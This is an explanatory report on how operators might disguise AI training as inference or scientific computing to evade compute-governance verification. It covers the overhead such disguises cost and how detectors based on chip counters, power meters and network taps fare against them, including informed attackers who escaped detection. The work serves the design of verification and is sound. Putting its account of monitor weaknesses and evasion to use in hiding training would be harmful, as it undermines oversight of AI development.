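# The overhead of disguising AI training as inference or scientific computing

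## Why a verifier must tell training from other work

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialized chips process a large body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts that data well. Inference is running the finished model for users. It uses the same kind of chip, as does much scientific computing, such as weather forecasting, climate modelling and the simulation of fluids or molecules.

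Several proposals for governing AI would let a data center run inference or scientific computing freely but require it to report its large training runs, keep them under a limit or give them up altogether. Such rules need a verifier, an outside party that checks whether the operator (whoever runs the workload on the monitored chips) is complying. An operator who wants to train in spite of the rule has a reason to make the run look like permitted work. A disguise is any change made for that purpose, and its overhead is the extra computing time, energy or training data that the disguised run needs to reach the same result. If the overhead is large enough, a rule can work even when detection is imperfect, but if it is small, the verifier must rely on detection alone.

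### The rules that need the distinction

Most of these rules count operations, meaning individual additions or multiplications, usually on floating-point numbers (hence the abbreviation FLOP). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts the size of a training run as a proxy for danger at present, but argues that danger will probably also come from later adjustments to trained models and from inference, and that better algorithms will make smaller runs dangerous.

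The rules in force in late 2026 concern reporting and transparency. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider must then notify the European Commission. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission could demand access to frontier models from that day and had an evaluation unit of 36 people. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year after the law passed, the state was still choosing how to implement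 it. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, characterizes all three states' laws by transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The United States has no federal counterpart. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations from October 2023 until it was rescinded in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). A new threshold of 10²⁵ has been proposed but not adopted. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized it as a cost to smaller developers, since it is about a hundred times lower than the computation used for leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

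Under laws of this kind, the developer counts its own operations and declares the total. A verifier who checks that total against how the chips were used must be able to tell training from inference, because a developer can leave a training run out of the declaration and report its chip-hours as other work.

Proposed international agreements would need, from the first day, to distinguish training from other work. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for halting the race to superhuman AI. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Inference on existing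 models would stay legal. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s (an NVIDIA data-center chip) would have to be in declared facilities. The drafters chose that threshold because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft's article on chip use requires operators to switch off their chips if verification cannot give sufficient assurance that the chips avoid prohibited work. If a verifier cannot tell training from inference, honest operators would therefore have to switch off their chips too. The draft also lists a blunter measure, slow network links between chips, which with 2025 algorithms allow inference but hardly any large-scale training. No international agreement of this kind is in force, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including this draft. Four of them would ban training,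 at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

### How two verification schemes run into the problem

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed one of the first technical schemes for checking whether developers follow rules on training. Firmware on each chip would save a copy of the weights held in its memory at random moments and record a short cryptographic fingerprint of the copy. The chip's owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. The verifier would re-run parts of the training to confirm that the recorded run produces the weights on the chip. Tracking chips from the factory onward would keep anyone from secretly stockpiling them.

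Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip, so they can check a sample. Shavit calculates how many inspections this would take for an owner of 100,000 chips, each of which saves a copy every ten days on average. About 771 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. A run the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ operations, would require about 24,300.

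Shavit acknowledges that there is "no straightforward way" to determine whether a chip is running a training job or exempt work such as climate modelling. Until someone finds a way, some chips must go without the logging firmware, and the scheme's guarantee covers only the chips that the owner has enrolled.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which the operator declares what its chips did, and the verifier checks that the declared work took place as described and that no large undeclared work took place beside it. They list six largely independent ways of checking: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, analog sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider thousands of high-end chips over several months, and warn that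 operators could probably get round the technical checks until much more research is done.

Baker and colleagues use power draw and similar readings only as a supplementary way to classify workloads. Such readings are too coarse to separate a permitted training run from a forbidden one, and many of the rules they consider depend on that distinction. For scientific work on AI chips, they list several options. The operator could move the work to ordinary processors, or the verifier could use a checking protocol made for that type of work, classify the job from its code or its pattern of data movement, or inspect it openly where nothing is confidential. They also suggest using common sense, since an AI company that reports spending $1 billion of computing on weather simulation should attract suspicion. Telling training from other work matters much more under an agreement like that of Scher and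 colleagues, which allows inference but forbids large-scale training.

### What happens in a training step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training step starts with a batch of tokens, often several million. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model layer by layer to predict every next token. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. A single number, the loss, then measures how wrong the predictions were.

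The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which tells how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. For each matrix multiplication of the forward pass it needs two: one yields the gradient for that layer's weights, the other passes the error on to the layer before. That adds 4N and brings the total to 6N per token, the estimate that Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, also use. (The count leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text and is usually a small part of the whole in a large model.)

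Each group of chips holding a copy of the model computes gradients from its own share of the batch. The groups then exchange and sum these gradients so that every copy makes the same change. The optimizer uses the sum to update the weights, and the next batch starts immediately. The usual optimizers keep two running averages for every parameter, so the update moves a lot of data through memory but does little arithmetic.

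Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that peak, 2,000 H100s would finish the run in about 92 days, and each step would last about two seconds with batches of four million tokens. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid this run, which is about six times its limit. It is below the European Union's threshold and far below California's.

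### Inference and simulation beside it

Inference uses only the forward pass, at about 2N operations per token, and has two phases. In the first, the chips process all the prompt's tokens together, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, and store intermediate results in a cache. In the second, they generate the answer one token at a time and must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new token. The arithmetic units spend much of this phase waiting for data, even when the service handles many users' requests at once.

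The total number of operations therefore cannot show what the chips were doing. Serving 15 trillion tokens to users with the 70-billion-parameter model takes 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of what training it took and still more than the draft agreement allows for a training run. Memory use is a better clue because training needs much more of it. To serve the model, the chips must hold its weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fit on two H100s. Training with a common optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1.1 terabytes, for the weights, gradients and running averages, plus more for the intermediate results that the backward pass reuses.

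A typical physical simulation divides space into a grid and gives each chip a block of cells. At every time step, the chips compute new values from the old ones and exchange edge values with neighbouring chips. Many such programs use 64-bit numbers, whereas AI work uses 16 bits or fewer, and memory speed often limits them. But a simulation can keep a whole cluster synchronised for weeks, as training does, so a regular pattern of computation and communication distinguishes training from inference better than from scientific computing.

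| | Training step | Reading a prompt | Generating tokens | Grid simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | about 6N per token | about 2N per token | about 2N per token | depends on the grid |
| Usual bottleneck | arithmetic | arithmetic | memory | often memory |
| Held in memory | weights, gradients, optimizer averages, intermediate results | weights, cache | weights, growing cache | grid values |
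| Traffic between servers | gradients across all copies, every step | prompts, sometimes the cache | answers, sometimes the cache | edge values between neighbours |
| Rhythm | regular, whole cluster | follows demand | follows demand | regular, whole cluster |

Ordinary engineering already blurs the distinctions between these columns. Operators split a batch into micro-batches so that chips holding different layers can work at the same time. With gradient accumulation, a chip runs several micro-batches in a row, adds up their gradients and exchanges only the total, so exchanges are less frequent. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set, often under one percent of the model's size. This shrinks the gradients to be exchanged accordingly and reduces the computation per token from about 6N toward 4N. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and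 updating the weights, and much of the run is inference. The draft of Scher and colleagues counts both fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning as training, so a verifier under that text would have to recognize them too.

### Tenants, owners and runs split between providers

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of operator. A cloud tenant rents chips by the hour and controls its own programs, but the provider owns the hardware, the host operating system and the software that divides the machine among customers. The provider can therefore read the chips' instruments without asking the tenant, and can act as the verifier or supply the verifier with data. An operator that owns the hardware controls all of the software and has physical access to the machines, so every reading a chip reports about itself passes through the party under suspicion. Rahman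 and Tajdari state that their detection results apply to owners only if some hardware mechanism stops the owner from switching off or falsifying the readings. Both kinds of operator must still run the backward pass to train a model.

A tenant can divide a training run so that the work on any single chip needs no disguise. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking a bank transfer into sums too small to report. The tenant can train in stages, each below the reporting threshold, and carry the partly trained weights from one account or provider to the next. Or several providers can each host a copy of the model and exchange updates occasionally. In experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, the second method matched standard training with about 500 times less communication. Those experiments used models of up to a billion parameters on four sites of eight H100s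 each, and nobody had shown that the method would work at frontier scale.

Seferis and Fist propose detecting training runs split across cloud providers by combining the providers' records. They expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host a frontier run, and these firms already record which hardware a customer reserves, for how long, and how much energy and network capacity it uses. If they also verify customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, someone can add up the parts of a run. The aim is to slow the developer down. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants its model within 18 months and treat a delay to three years or more as effectively safe. Such reporting was only partly in place when they wrote. The total is also correct only if each provider has first recognized which of its jobs were training, so a disguise that works at one provider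 makes the combined total wrong.

Shavit considers the same problem across owners, who could each contribute a small share of their chips to one training run, and proposes treating the world's chips as a single pool and sampling from all of it. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Catching much smaller runs would require an impractical number of inspections and inspectors.

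### Where a verifier can look

The easiest readings to collect come from on-chip counters, which a chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari used nine from NVIDIA's standard monitoring software: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its host. They read them once a second, without accessing code, weights or data. Training tends to show sustained high power, a large and steady amount of occupied memory, and a repeating pattern. Using such features, their classifier correctly labelled 98.2 percent of cases across the whole collection. When the operator rents the chips, the provider controls these counters. When the operator owns the chips, the verifier depends on the chip's own security features. Baker and colleagues call the record of such features mixed at best, since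 single researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken them.

A board probe, a sensor on the power cable of a single accelerator, avoids that dependence because it belongs to the verifier. It can also take readings far more often than once a second. If a training step lasts two seconds, one reading a second is too few to show how power changes within the step, but thousands of readings can show it rising through the forward and backward passes and dropping while the chip waits for gradients. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment by Maia and colleagues (2022) that recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a graphics chip's power cable. The drawback is that probes are hard to install. Baker and colleagues note that precise measurement of each chip may mean altering the server to fit a device between chip and power supply, thousands of times over, and the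 owner will want proof that the device is not used to spy.

For a rack or a whole building, a few standard electricity meters may be enough. Such a meter also belongs to the verifier, but it stands on the owner's premises, so inspectors must look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. It measures the total power of everything behind it, including cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, which the verifier can subtract only approximately. The chips in synchronized training pause together, which partly makes up for the lost detail. If each of 2,000 chips drew 200 watts less during the exchange of gradients, the meter would register a dip of 400 kilowatts at every step. In inference, users' requests arrive at different moments, so their variations in power largely even out. A study of Microsoft's cloud by Patel and colleagues (2023), which Rahman and Tajdari cite as independent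 support, found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference across a large fleet. Energy readings over a longer period also set an upper limit on how much undeclared computation can have taken place.

A network tap records or fingerprints the traffic on a data link. Training leaves its largest trace here, because the gradients of the 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, come to 140 gigabytes per copy at every step, while prompts and answers take a few bytes per token. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, both sides vet the device, so that the verifier can trust its records and the operator can trust that it leaks nothing. Links between chips inside a server carry terabytes a second over proprietary connections, and tapping them would require redesigning the hardware. Links between servers run at around 100 gigabytes a second and are easier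 to reach, but a tap there would miss traffic that stays inside a server. In either place, the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in somewhere between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so the tap would have to sample it or analyze it on the spot. Encryption hides the traffic's content but not its volume or timing, and inference also produces heavy traffic when a very large model is spread over many servers.

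## How to measure what a disguise costs

Researchers measure the overhead of disguises in different units, so a larger percentage does not always mean a greater slowdown. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested four classes of disguise on one chip and reports overheads between 28.1 and 69.3 percent. These figures are the share of speed lost, which cannot exceed 100 percent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports 159 percent for a disguise of another class, but this figure is the extra time taken, which has no upper limit. Despite its higher percentage, that disguise delays the operator less than the one at 69.3 percent.

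### Speed and learning

The throughput penalty p is the share of training tokens per second that the operator loses:

p = 1 − (tokens per second with the disguise) / (tokens per second without it)

Decoy work (permitted computation that the operator runs beside training to change what a monitor sees) adds nothing to the count of tokens. A run that keeps the fraction 1 − p of its speed needs 1/(1 − p) times as long for the same tokens on the same chips. Subtracting one gives the fractional slowdown c, the extra time per token:

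c = 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p)

The two are nearly equal for small penalties. A p of 5 percent is a c of 5.3 percent, but a p of 50 percent is a c of 100 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp's lowest penalty, 28.1 percent, means 39 percent more time, and their highest, 69.3 percent, means 226 percent more. The slowdown of 159 percent corresponds to a p of only 61 percent. Kimpson and colleagues quote the 28 and 69 percent figures beside their own slowdowns without converting them.

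Neither p nor c measures how far the loss falls per token. Some disguises don't change the speed but make each token less useful, so the operator needs more tokens. The learning cost L is the number of extra tokens needed to reach the same loss, as a fraction of the honest run's tokens. To measure it, Kimpson and colleagues trained a small model on 400 million tokens with a disguise, then looked up how many tokens honest training had needed to reach the same final loss. For one disguise L was 93 percent, meaning that honest training had reached that loss after about 207 million tokens. For another, L was 267 percent. They measured no slowdown for the second disguise and expected none for the first, so measuring only tokens per second would put the overhead of both at about zero.

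### The combined multiplier

An honest run that processes D tokens at r tokens per second takes D/r seconds. A disguised run needs D(1 + L) tokens and processes them at r(1 − p) tokens per second, so it takes

D(1 + L) / (r(1 − p)) = (D/r) × (1 + c)(1 + L)

The combined multiplier is (1 + c)(1 + L). If the slowdown c and the learning penalty L are both 50 percent, the run takes 2.25 times as long, whereas adding the percentages would give only twice as long.

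The formula is reliable when c and L come from the same disguised run, but it can mislead when they come from separate experiments, because a single change may affect both. The clearest example is batch size. A larger batch saves time by requiring fewer gradient exchanges per token, but it also results in fewer weight updates. Kimpson and colleagues use a formula by McCandlish and colleagues (2018), in which progress per token is proportional to 1/(B + B₀). Here B is the batch size, and B₀ is a scale, set by the model and its data, above which larger batches bring little benefit.

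Suppose an operator starts with B equal to B₀, spends a fifth of each step exchanging gradients, and then doubles the batch. Training now needs 50 percent more tokens, but time per token falls by 10 percent, so c is −0.1 and the multiplier is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. A test on one chip would miss the time saving because it involves no gradient exchange.

A shortage of text can also raise L. At a learning cost of 267 percent, a run planned for 15 trillion tokens would need 55 trillion. An operator who runs out of fresh data must repeat old data, which brings diminishing returns (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

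### Figures that do not fit the formula

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran training beside permitted inference on one chip and set training's target share of the chip's time at 25, 50 or 75 percent. A 25 percent share would make the run take four times as long if training speed were proportional to its share of time. The actual slowdown could be larger, because two programs on one chip can slow each other down, or smaller, because one can use capacity that the other leaves idle. Kimpson reports neither tokens per second nor loss, so the paper doesn't show how much training slowed.

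Rahman takes the number of operations performed and multiplies it by an efficiency between 0 and 1, then by a second factor for model quality. An efficiency of 0.5 doubles the operations needed. Rahman also gives costs in dollars of hardware, which depend on chip prices and how long the operator is willing to wait.

The hidden-compute bound β in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) is the most undeclared computation that an energy reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity. It does not measure overhead, so a β of 0.4 does not indicate how much longer a disguised run takes. It also includes every operation that the chip executes, whereas estimates of training computation usually include only those the model requires and leave out any that the chips repeat to save memory.

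Rahman and Tajdari measured detection but not overhead. They call the economics of idle time and decoy work "unviable at frontier scale" without giving a figure, and leave the performance penalty of their hardest disguises to future work.

### A 29-day run

A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, on 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (4 × 10¹⁸ in total). That rate per chip is realistic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta got 400 trillion operations a second from each of 16,384 H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent of a peak of 2,250 trillion on NVIDIA's newer B300, or about 473 trillion. Including the slow periods after restarts lowers that to 18 percent, or 405 trillion.

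| Published cost | Multiplier | Days on 10,000 chips | Extra chips to finish in 29 days | Honest run with the same result as 29 disguised days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 29 | 0 | 10²⁵ operations |
| p = 28.1% | 1.39 | 40 | 3,900 | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| L = 93% | 1.93 | 56 | 9,300 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| p = 69.3% | 3.26 | 94 | 22,600 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| L = 267% | 3.67 | 106 | 26,700 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

The table is an illustration. Both throughput penalties come from tests on a single chip, and both learning penalties come from a model with 30 million parameters. The highest learning penalty was 267 percent, plus or minus 33 percentage points, across three repetitions. That uncertainty alone means the figure in the last row could be anywhere from 97 to 116 days.

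The figures in the extra chips column are based on the assumption that ten percent more chips do ten percent more work. In practice, larger clusters lose some efficiency. Meta's rate per chip was 430 trillion on 8,192 chips and 400 trillion on twice as many. If every doubling reduced the rate per chip by the same 7 percent, the figure in the last row would be about 32,700 extra chips.

The last column is for an operator who will neither wait nor add chips, and so stops on day 29 with a weaker model. That model is roughly as good as one from an undisguised run of the size shown. Even in the row with the highest overhead, that size is 2.7 times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so the disguise makes the violation smaller but doesn't bring it under the limit.

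How much a delay hurts an operator depends on how fast its rivals progress. Rahman calculates the longest run worth starting with a formula by Sevilla and colleagues (2022), which divides one by the sum of three yearly growth rates: computing power per dollar, the efficiency of algorithms, and spending. A longer run would finish behind a rival that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. At recent growth rates the limit is about four and a half months, so even the 106-day run is within it. The 92-day run on 2,000 H100s described earlier would exceed the limit, because a multiplier of 1.93 stretches it to 178 days. Rahman estimates that the limit would be about two years under an agreement that slowed all three kinds of growth, so the same delay would deter an operator much less.

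### Which honest run to compare with

The penalty p can change even when the disguise stays the same, because it depends on the honest speed in its denominator. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 558 trillion operations a second per chip in runs that took 128 H100s about five days. Meta's 400 trillion on the same type of chip is 28 percent lower. Neither run was disguised, yet the gap is as large as the smallest penalty that Gargiulo and Kulp found. A fair comparison therefore needs the same model, the same number of chips and equally good software. It also needs to measure both runs over the same stretch of time. With the Beam figures, comparing a disguised run's overall average with an honest run's best steady speed would show a 14 percent penalty even if the disguise had no overhead.

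Gargiulo and Kulp use a full fine-tune of the same model, which updates every weight, as the baseline for all four classes. But the disguise with the 69.3 percent penalty is a form of LoRA, which is normally much faster than full fine-tuning. Judging by the operation counts given earlier (4N per token against 6N), undisguised LoRA could run up to 1.5 times as fast. Measured against LoRA at that speed, the penalty would be about 80 percent and the multiplier 4.9 instead of 3.26. The right baseline is whichever method the operator would have used if there were no rule.

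Tuning also affects the overhead. When Kimpson and colleagues tuned the optimizer separately for the honest and disguised runs, the learning overhead fell from 93 percent to 81, which shortens the 56-day run to 52 days. A real operator would have months to search for such reductions. A verifier who relies on overhead to deter disguised training should therefore treat a measured figure as specific to the version the researchers built, and expect a determined operator to achieve a lower one.

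### Decoy work that earns money

Gargiulo and Kulp count all decoy inference as wasted chip time, which is right if the operator throws the answers away. But an AI company with many users has real requests to serve. Suppose decoy work takes half of the chips' time and p is 50 percent. The 29-day run then takes 58 days and occupies about 579,000 chip-days, against 289,000 for an undisguised run. If the decoy work is useless, the disguise wastes 289,000 chip-days. If it serves customers who would otherwise have needed the same amount of chip time elsewhere, the disguise adds nothing to the company's total chip-days, though training still finishes 29 days later.

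Most cases will fall somewhere in between. If s is the share of chip time spent on decoy work, and v is the value of a decoy hour relative to an ordinary paid hour, the net use of chips is the time multiplier times (1 − s × v). With s at 0.5 and v at 0.6, that is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times the chip time of the honest run. The value v will often be below one, because customers send requests when it suits them and expect quick answers, and shaping the work to hide training makes the service worse. A tenant without customers of its own pays rent for every decoy hour and earns nothing from it. Decoy work is therefore cheapest for large AI companies, which are also the most able to train a frontier model.

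### Energy and equipment

Two disguises with the same time multiplier can use very different amounts of energy. If pauses stretch a run to 3.26 times its length and an idle chip draws a quarter of its working power (an assumed figure), the run uses about 1.6 times the energy. If decoy work at full power fills the same gaps, the run uses 3.26 times the energy. Some of the extra energy goes to parts other than the AI chip. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared power at the wall socket with the chip's own reading. The difference was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work but 180 to 230 watts for four families of disguise, which kept the main processor busy.

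Other costs do not appear in p, c or L. Kimpson and colleagues describe energy storage between the chips and the meter that would smooth out the power pattern of training. It would not slow the run, but the operator would have to buy and maintain the equipment, replace it as it wears, and pay for the energy lost in every cycle. If a study measured only throughput, this disguise would appear to be free. Extra chips raise a similar problem. An operator who already owns idle ones pays for little more than electricity, while one who must buy them also pays for the hardware and leaves a record of the purchase.

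### Whether the model is as good

The throughput penalty counts every token as equally useful, so it doesn't check training quality as the learning cost does by requiring both runs to reach the same loss. This matters most for the 94-day row of the table, which is based on the LoRA disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp note that restricting which parameters can change limits what the training can achieve. An operator trying to build a new model from scratch may not get an equivalent one with LoRA, however long the run.

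Some disguises may also force the operator to train a smaller model than it would like, for instance because each site has too little memory. For any number of operations, one balance between model size and amount of training text works best, and a model that is too small for its budget ends with a higher loss. Rahman's second factor corrects for this by counting only the operations that a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss. Rahman considers the correction too harsh when the imbalance is modest, since developers often choose a smaller model because it costs less to serve to users.

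## What monitors of on-chip counters detect

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published detection rates for 20 families of disguise against a monitor of on-chip counters. They did not measure overhead, and a disguise that escapes detection half the time would matter little if it also made training twenty times slower.

### How the detector works

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop card to the data-center B200, and read nine counters once a second. Of these runs, 446 were ordinary training, 421 were disguised training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idling. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters, and no run used more than eight chips in one machine. The recordings total about 65 hours, so the average run lasted less than three minutes.

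A snapshot of how hard a chip is working is not enough to recognize training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of inference and similar work without a backward pass on an H100, and 101 of them had an arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved through memory) within the range for training. Their detector therefore relies on how the readings change over time.

The software cuts each recording into overlapping windows, usually of 30 seconds, and computes 166 numbers for each. Most are statistics of a single counter, such as its average, range and variability. Others measure how closely a reading resembles those from one to 20 seconds earlier, which reveals repeating patterns, or how quickly memory fills at the start. A random forest then labels the window by a vote of 400 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the examples.

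The labelling has two stages. The first uses all 166 numbers to separate AI work from everything else. The second separates training from inference. It leaves out the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed and uses only the shape and rhythm of the signal, so an operator gains nothing at this stage by merely holding the chip at levels typical of inference.

A verifier will encounter chip models for which it has no examples. To simulate this, Rahman and Tajdari held out each of their nine chip models in turn, trained the detector on the other eight, and tested it on the one held out. On undisguised work, the detector was at least 99.4 percent accurate for every model. A detector trained on a single consumer card often did worse than random guessing on data-center chips, so the verifier needs examples from varied hardware. All nine models are NVIDIA products released since 2020, and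 the result may not hold for chips from Google, AMD or Huawei.

### Five rounds of disguise and retraining

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari wrote new disguises to exploit the current detector's weaknesses, then retrained the detector on examples that included them. After retraining, it had a 100 percent detection rate on every disguise it had been trained on. A real operator may use a disguise that the verifier has never seen, so they also ran unseen-method tests, in which they left one family of disguises out of the training examples and measured the detection rate on that family alone.

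| Round | Class of disguise | Detector trained only on undisguised work | Previous round's detector | Retrained detector, unseen-method test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reduced or irregular chip use | 6–96% | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | less memory, imitation of other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | training presented as inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | combinations of earlier classes | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
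| 4, several chips | disguised training across up to eight chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | informed attackers | not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The results in the third column are the most discouraging for a verifier, because a detector can completely miss a disguise it wasn't trained on, even if it is nearly perfect on ordinary workloads. The results in the last column are much better, partly because training on some disguises helps the detector catch others. New features also helped, such as the energy used so far and the relation between power and memory use. The researchers added these two after the third round, arguing that no schedule can avoid the energy use of the backward pass.

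Attackers who could study the fourth-round detector escaped it up to 94 percent of the time. Even a detector retrained on other attacks of this kind missed an attack it had not been trained on 13 to 57 percent of the time.

Kimpson objects that a verifier can fit such a classifier only to disguises it has anticipated. Tests on unseen methods partly address this objection, but all 20 families come from the same study, and all its disguises work through PyTorch, the usual programming framework for AI. Some families are also so similar that leaving one out of the fitting still leaves a similar one in. An operator with a large engineering staff could build disguises that differ from the verifier's examples much more than these families differ from each other.

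### Six figures that are easy to confuse

The paper contains several headline percentages, and they answer different questions.

| Figure | What it measures | Disguises in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 98.2% | accuracy on 30-second windows from the whole collection | familiar ones |
| 97.6% | mean accuracy on ordinary workloads left out of the examples | none |
| 95.2% | mean detection rate over 18 families | unfamiliar |
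| 92.2% | mean detection rate over all 20 families | unfamiliar, two from informed attackers |
| 99.6–100% | detection rates for the four multi-chip families | unfamiliar |
| 42.6% | detection rate for the hardest family | unfamiliar, from an informed attacker |

The paper presents the 98.2 percent figure as a baseline for undisguised work, but it covers 1,396 runs, all but eight of the collection, so nearly all the disguised runs must be included. The researchers kept each run's windows in either the training set or the test set, but they could still train on one run of a disguise and test on another. The figure therefore measures how well the detector performs when the verifier already knows the disguise.

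This figure is also an accuracy, so it combines missed training runs and false alarms. In this test, the detector caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other runs. Accuracy weights these two rates by the share of training runs in the collection, which was about 62 percent. A detector that labeled every run as training would therefore have been about 62 percent accurate.

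Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2 percent as the mean detection rate in the unseen-method tests with informed attackers included. The correct figure is 92.2 percent, which means the detector misses 7.8 percent of disguised training, more than four times the 1.8 percent implied by their figure.

Even the correct averages overstate how well the detector would do against an operator, who will use one disguise and choose it for its chance of success. Of the 18 families behind the 95.2 percent average, 14 had detection rates above 97 percent and one had 93.9 percent. The other three had 87.3, 80.4 and 59.1 percent. Ten of the 20 families consist of a single version, so nobody knows how much their detection rates would change with a small variation.

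The 59.1 percent may be too low for the final detector. It is the result for a family of disguises from the first round. According to an appendix, each test used only disguises from the same and earlier rounds, so the detector would have had just two other families to train on. The main text, however, describes training on all the other families.

The multi-chip result is the most relevant to large training runs, because nobody trains a frontier model on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the high rates to traffic between chips, which follows a different pattern in training than in inference. But none of their nine counters measures the dedicated links that carry most of this traffic inside a server, so the detector can have picked it up only through its effects on other readings, such as power or utilization. The four multi-chip families also form two related pairs, so calling a family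 "unfamiliar" overstates how new it was to the detector. No test spanned more than one machine, so the results do not cover the slower network between servers that a frontier run depends on.

### Eighty-eight false alarms a day

At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, a chip that never trains anything would set off about 88 alarms a day, because a day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. Starting a new window every 15 seconds, as in the test, would raise that to 176. At 88 alarms per chip, a data center with 10,000 such chips would produce about 880,000 a day.

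Most alarms would be false wherever training is rare. If one window in a thousand came from training, the verifier would get about 31 false alarms for each true one. It must therefore combine results from several windows before anyone acts on an alarm. Kimpson's monitor, which uses a board probe, does this on a small scale by raising an alarm only when three of five successive windows look wrong. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

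Longer windows improved accuracy only slightly, from 98.15 percent with five-second windows to between 98.2 and 99.0 percent with windows from 15 seconds to two minutes. If the errors were random noise, the two-minute windows should have removed most of them, because they contain 24 times as many readings. It seems more likely that certain kinds of permitted work resemble training for as long as they run. If so, an honest operator with a lot of such work would get far more than 88 alarms per chip, while most other operators would get far fewer.

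It is hard to tell from this collection how common such work is in a real data center. The workloads Rahman and Tajdari say they left out include inference for many simultaneous users, data processing and predictive analytics. A large AI company's inference chips mainly serve many users at once, so the false-alarm rate at such a company could be well above or below 3 percent.

The verifier has some control over the rate. The detector estimates the probability that the window contains training, and the verifier chooses the threshold for an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set it low and accept more false alarms. A cloud provider would set it higher to avoid troubling its customers.

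### Whether the counters can be trusted

Even without tampering, a counter may be inaccurate. Kimpson and colleagues note that NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of 5 percent for power readings on two old chip generations, but no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the chip inside the A100. Rahman and Tajdari compared the desktop card's counter with a wall-socket meter and found that the two agreed closely on undisguised work. The meter's reading rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt that the counter reported. They did not make this comparison on a data-center chip.

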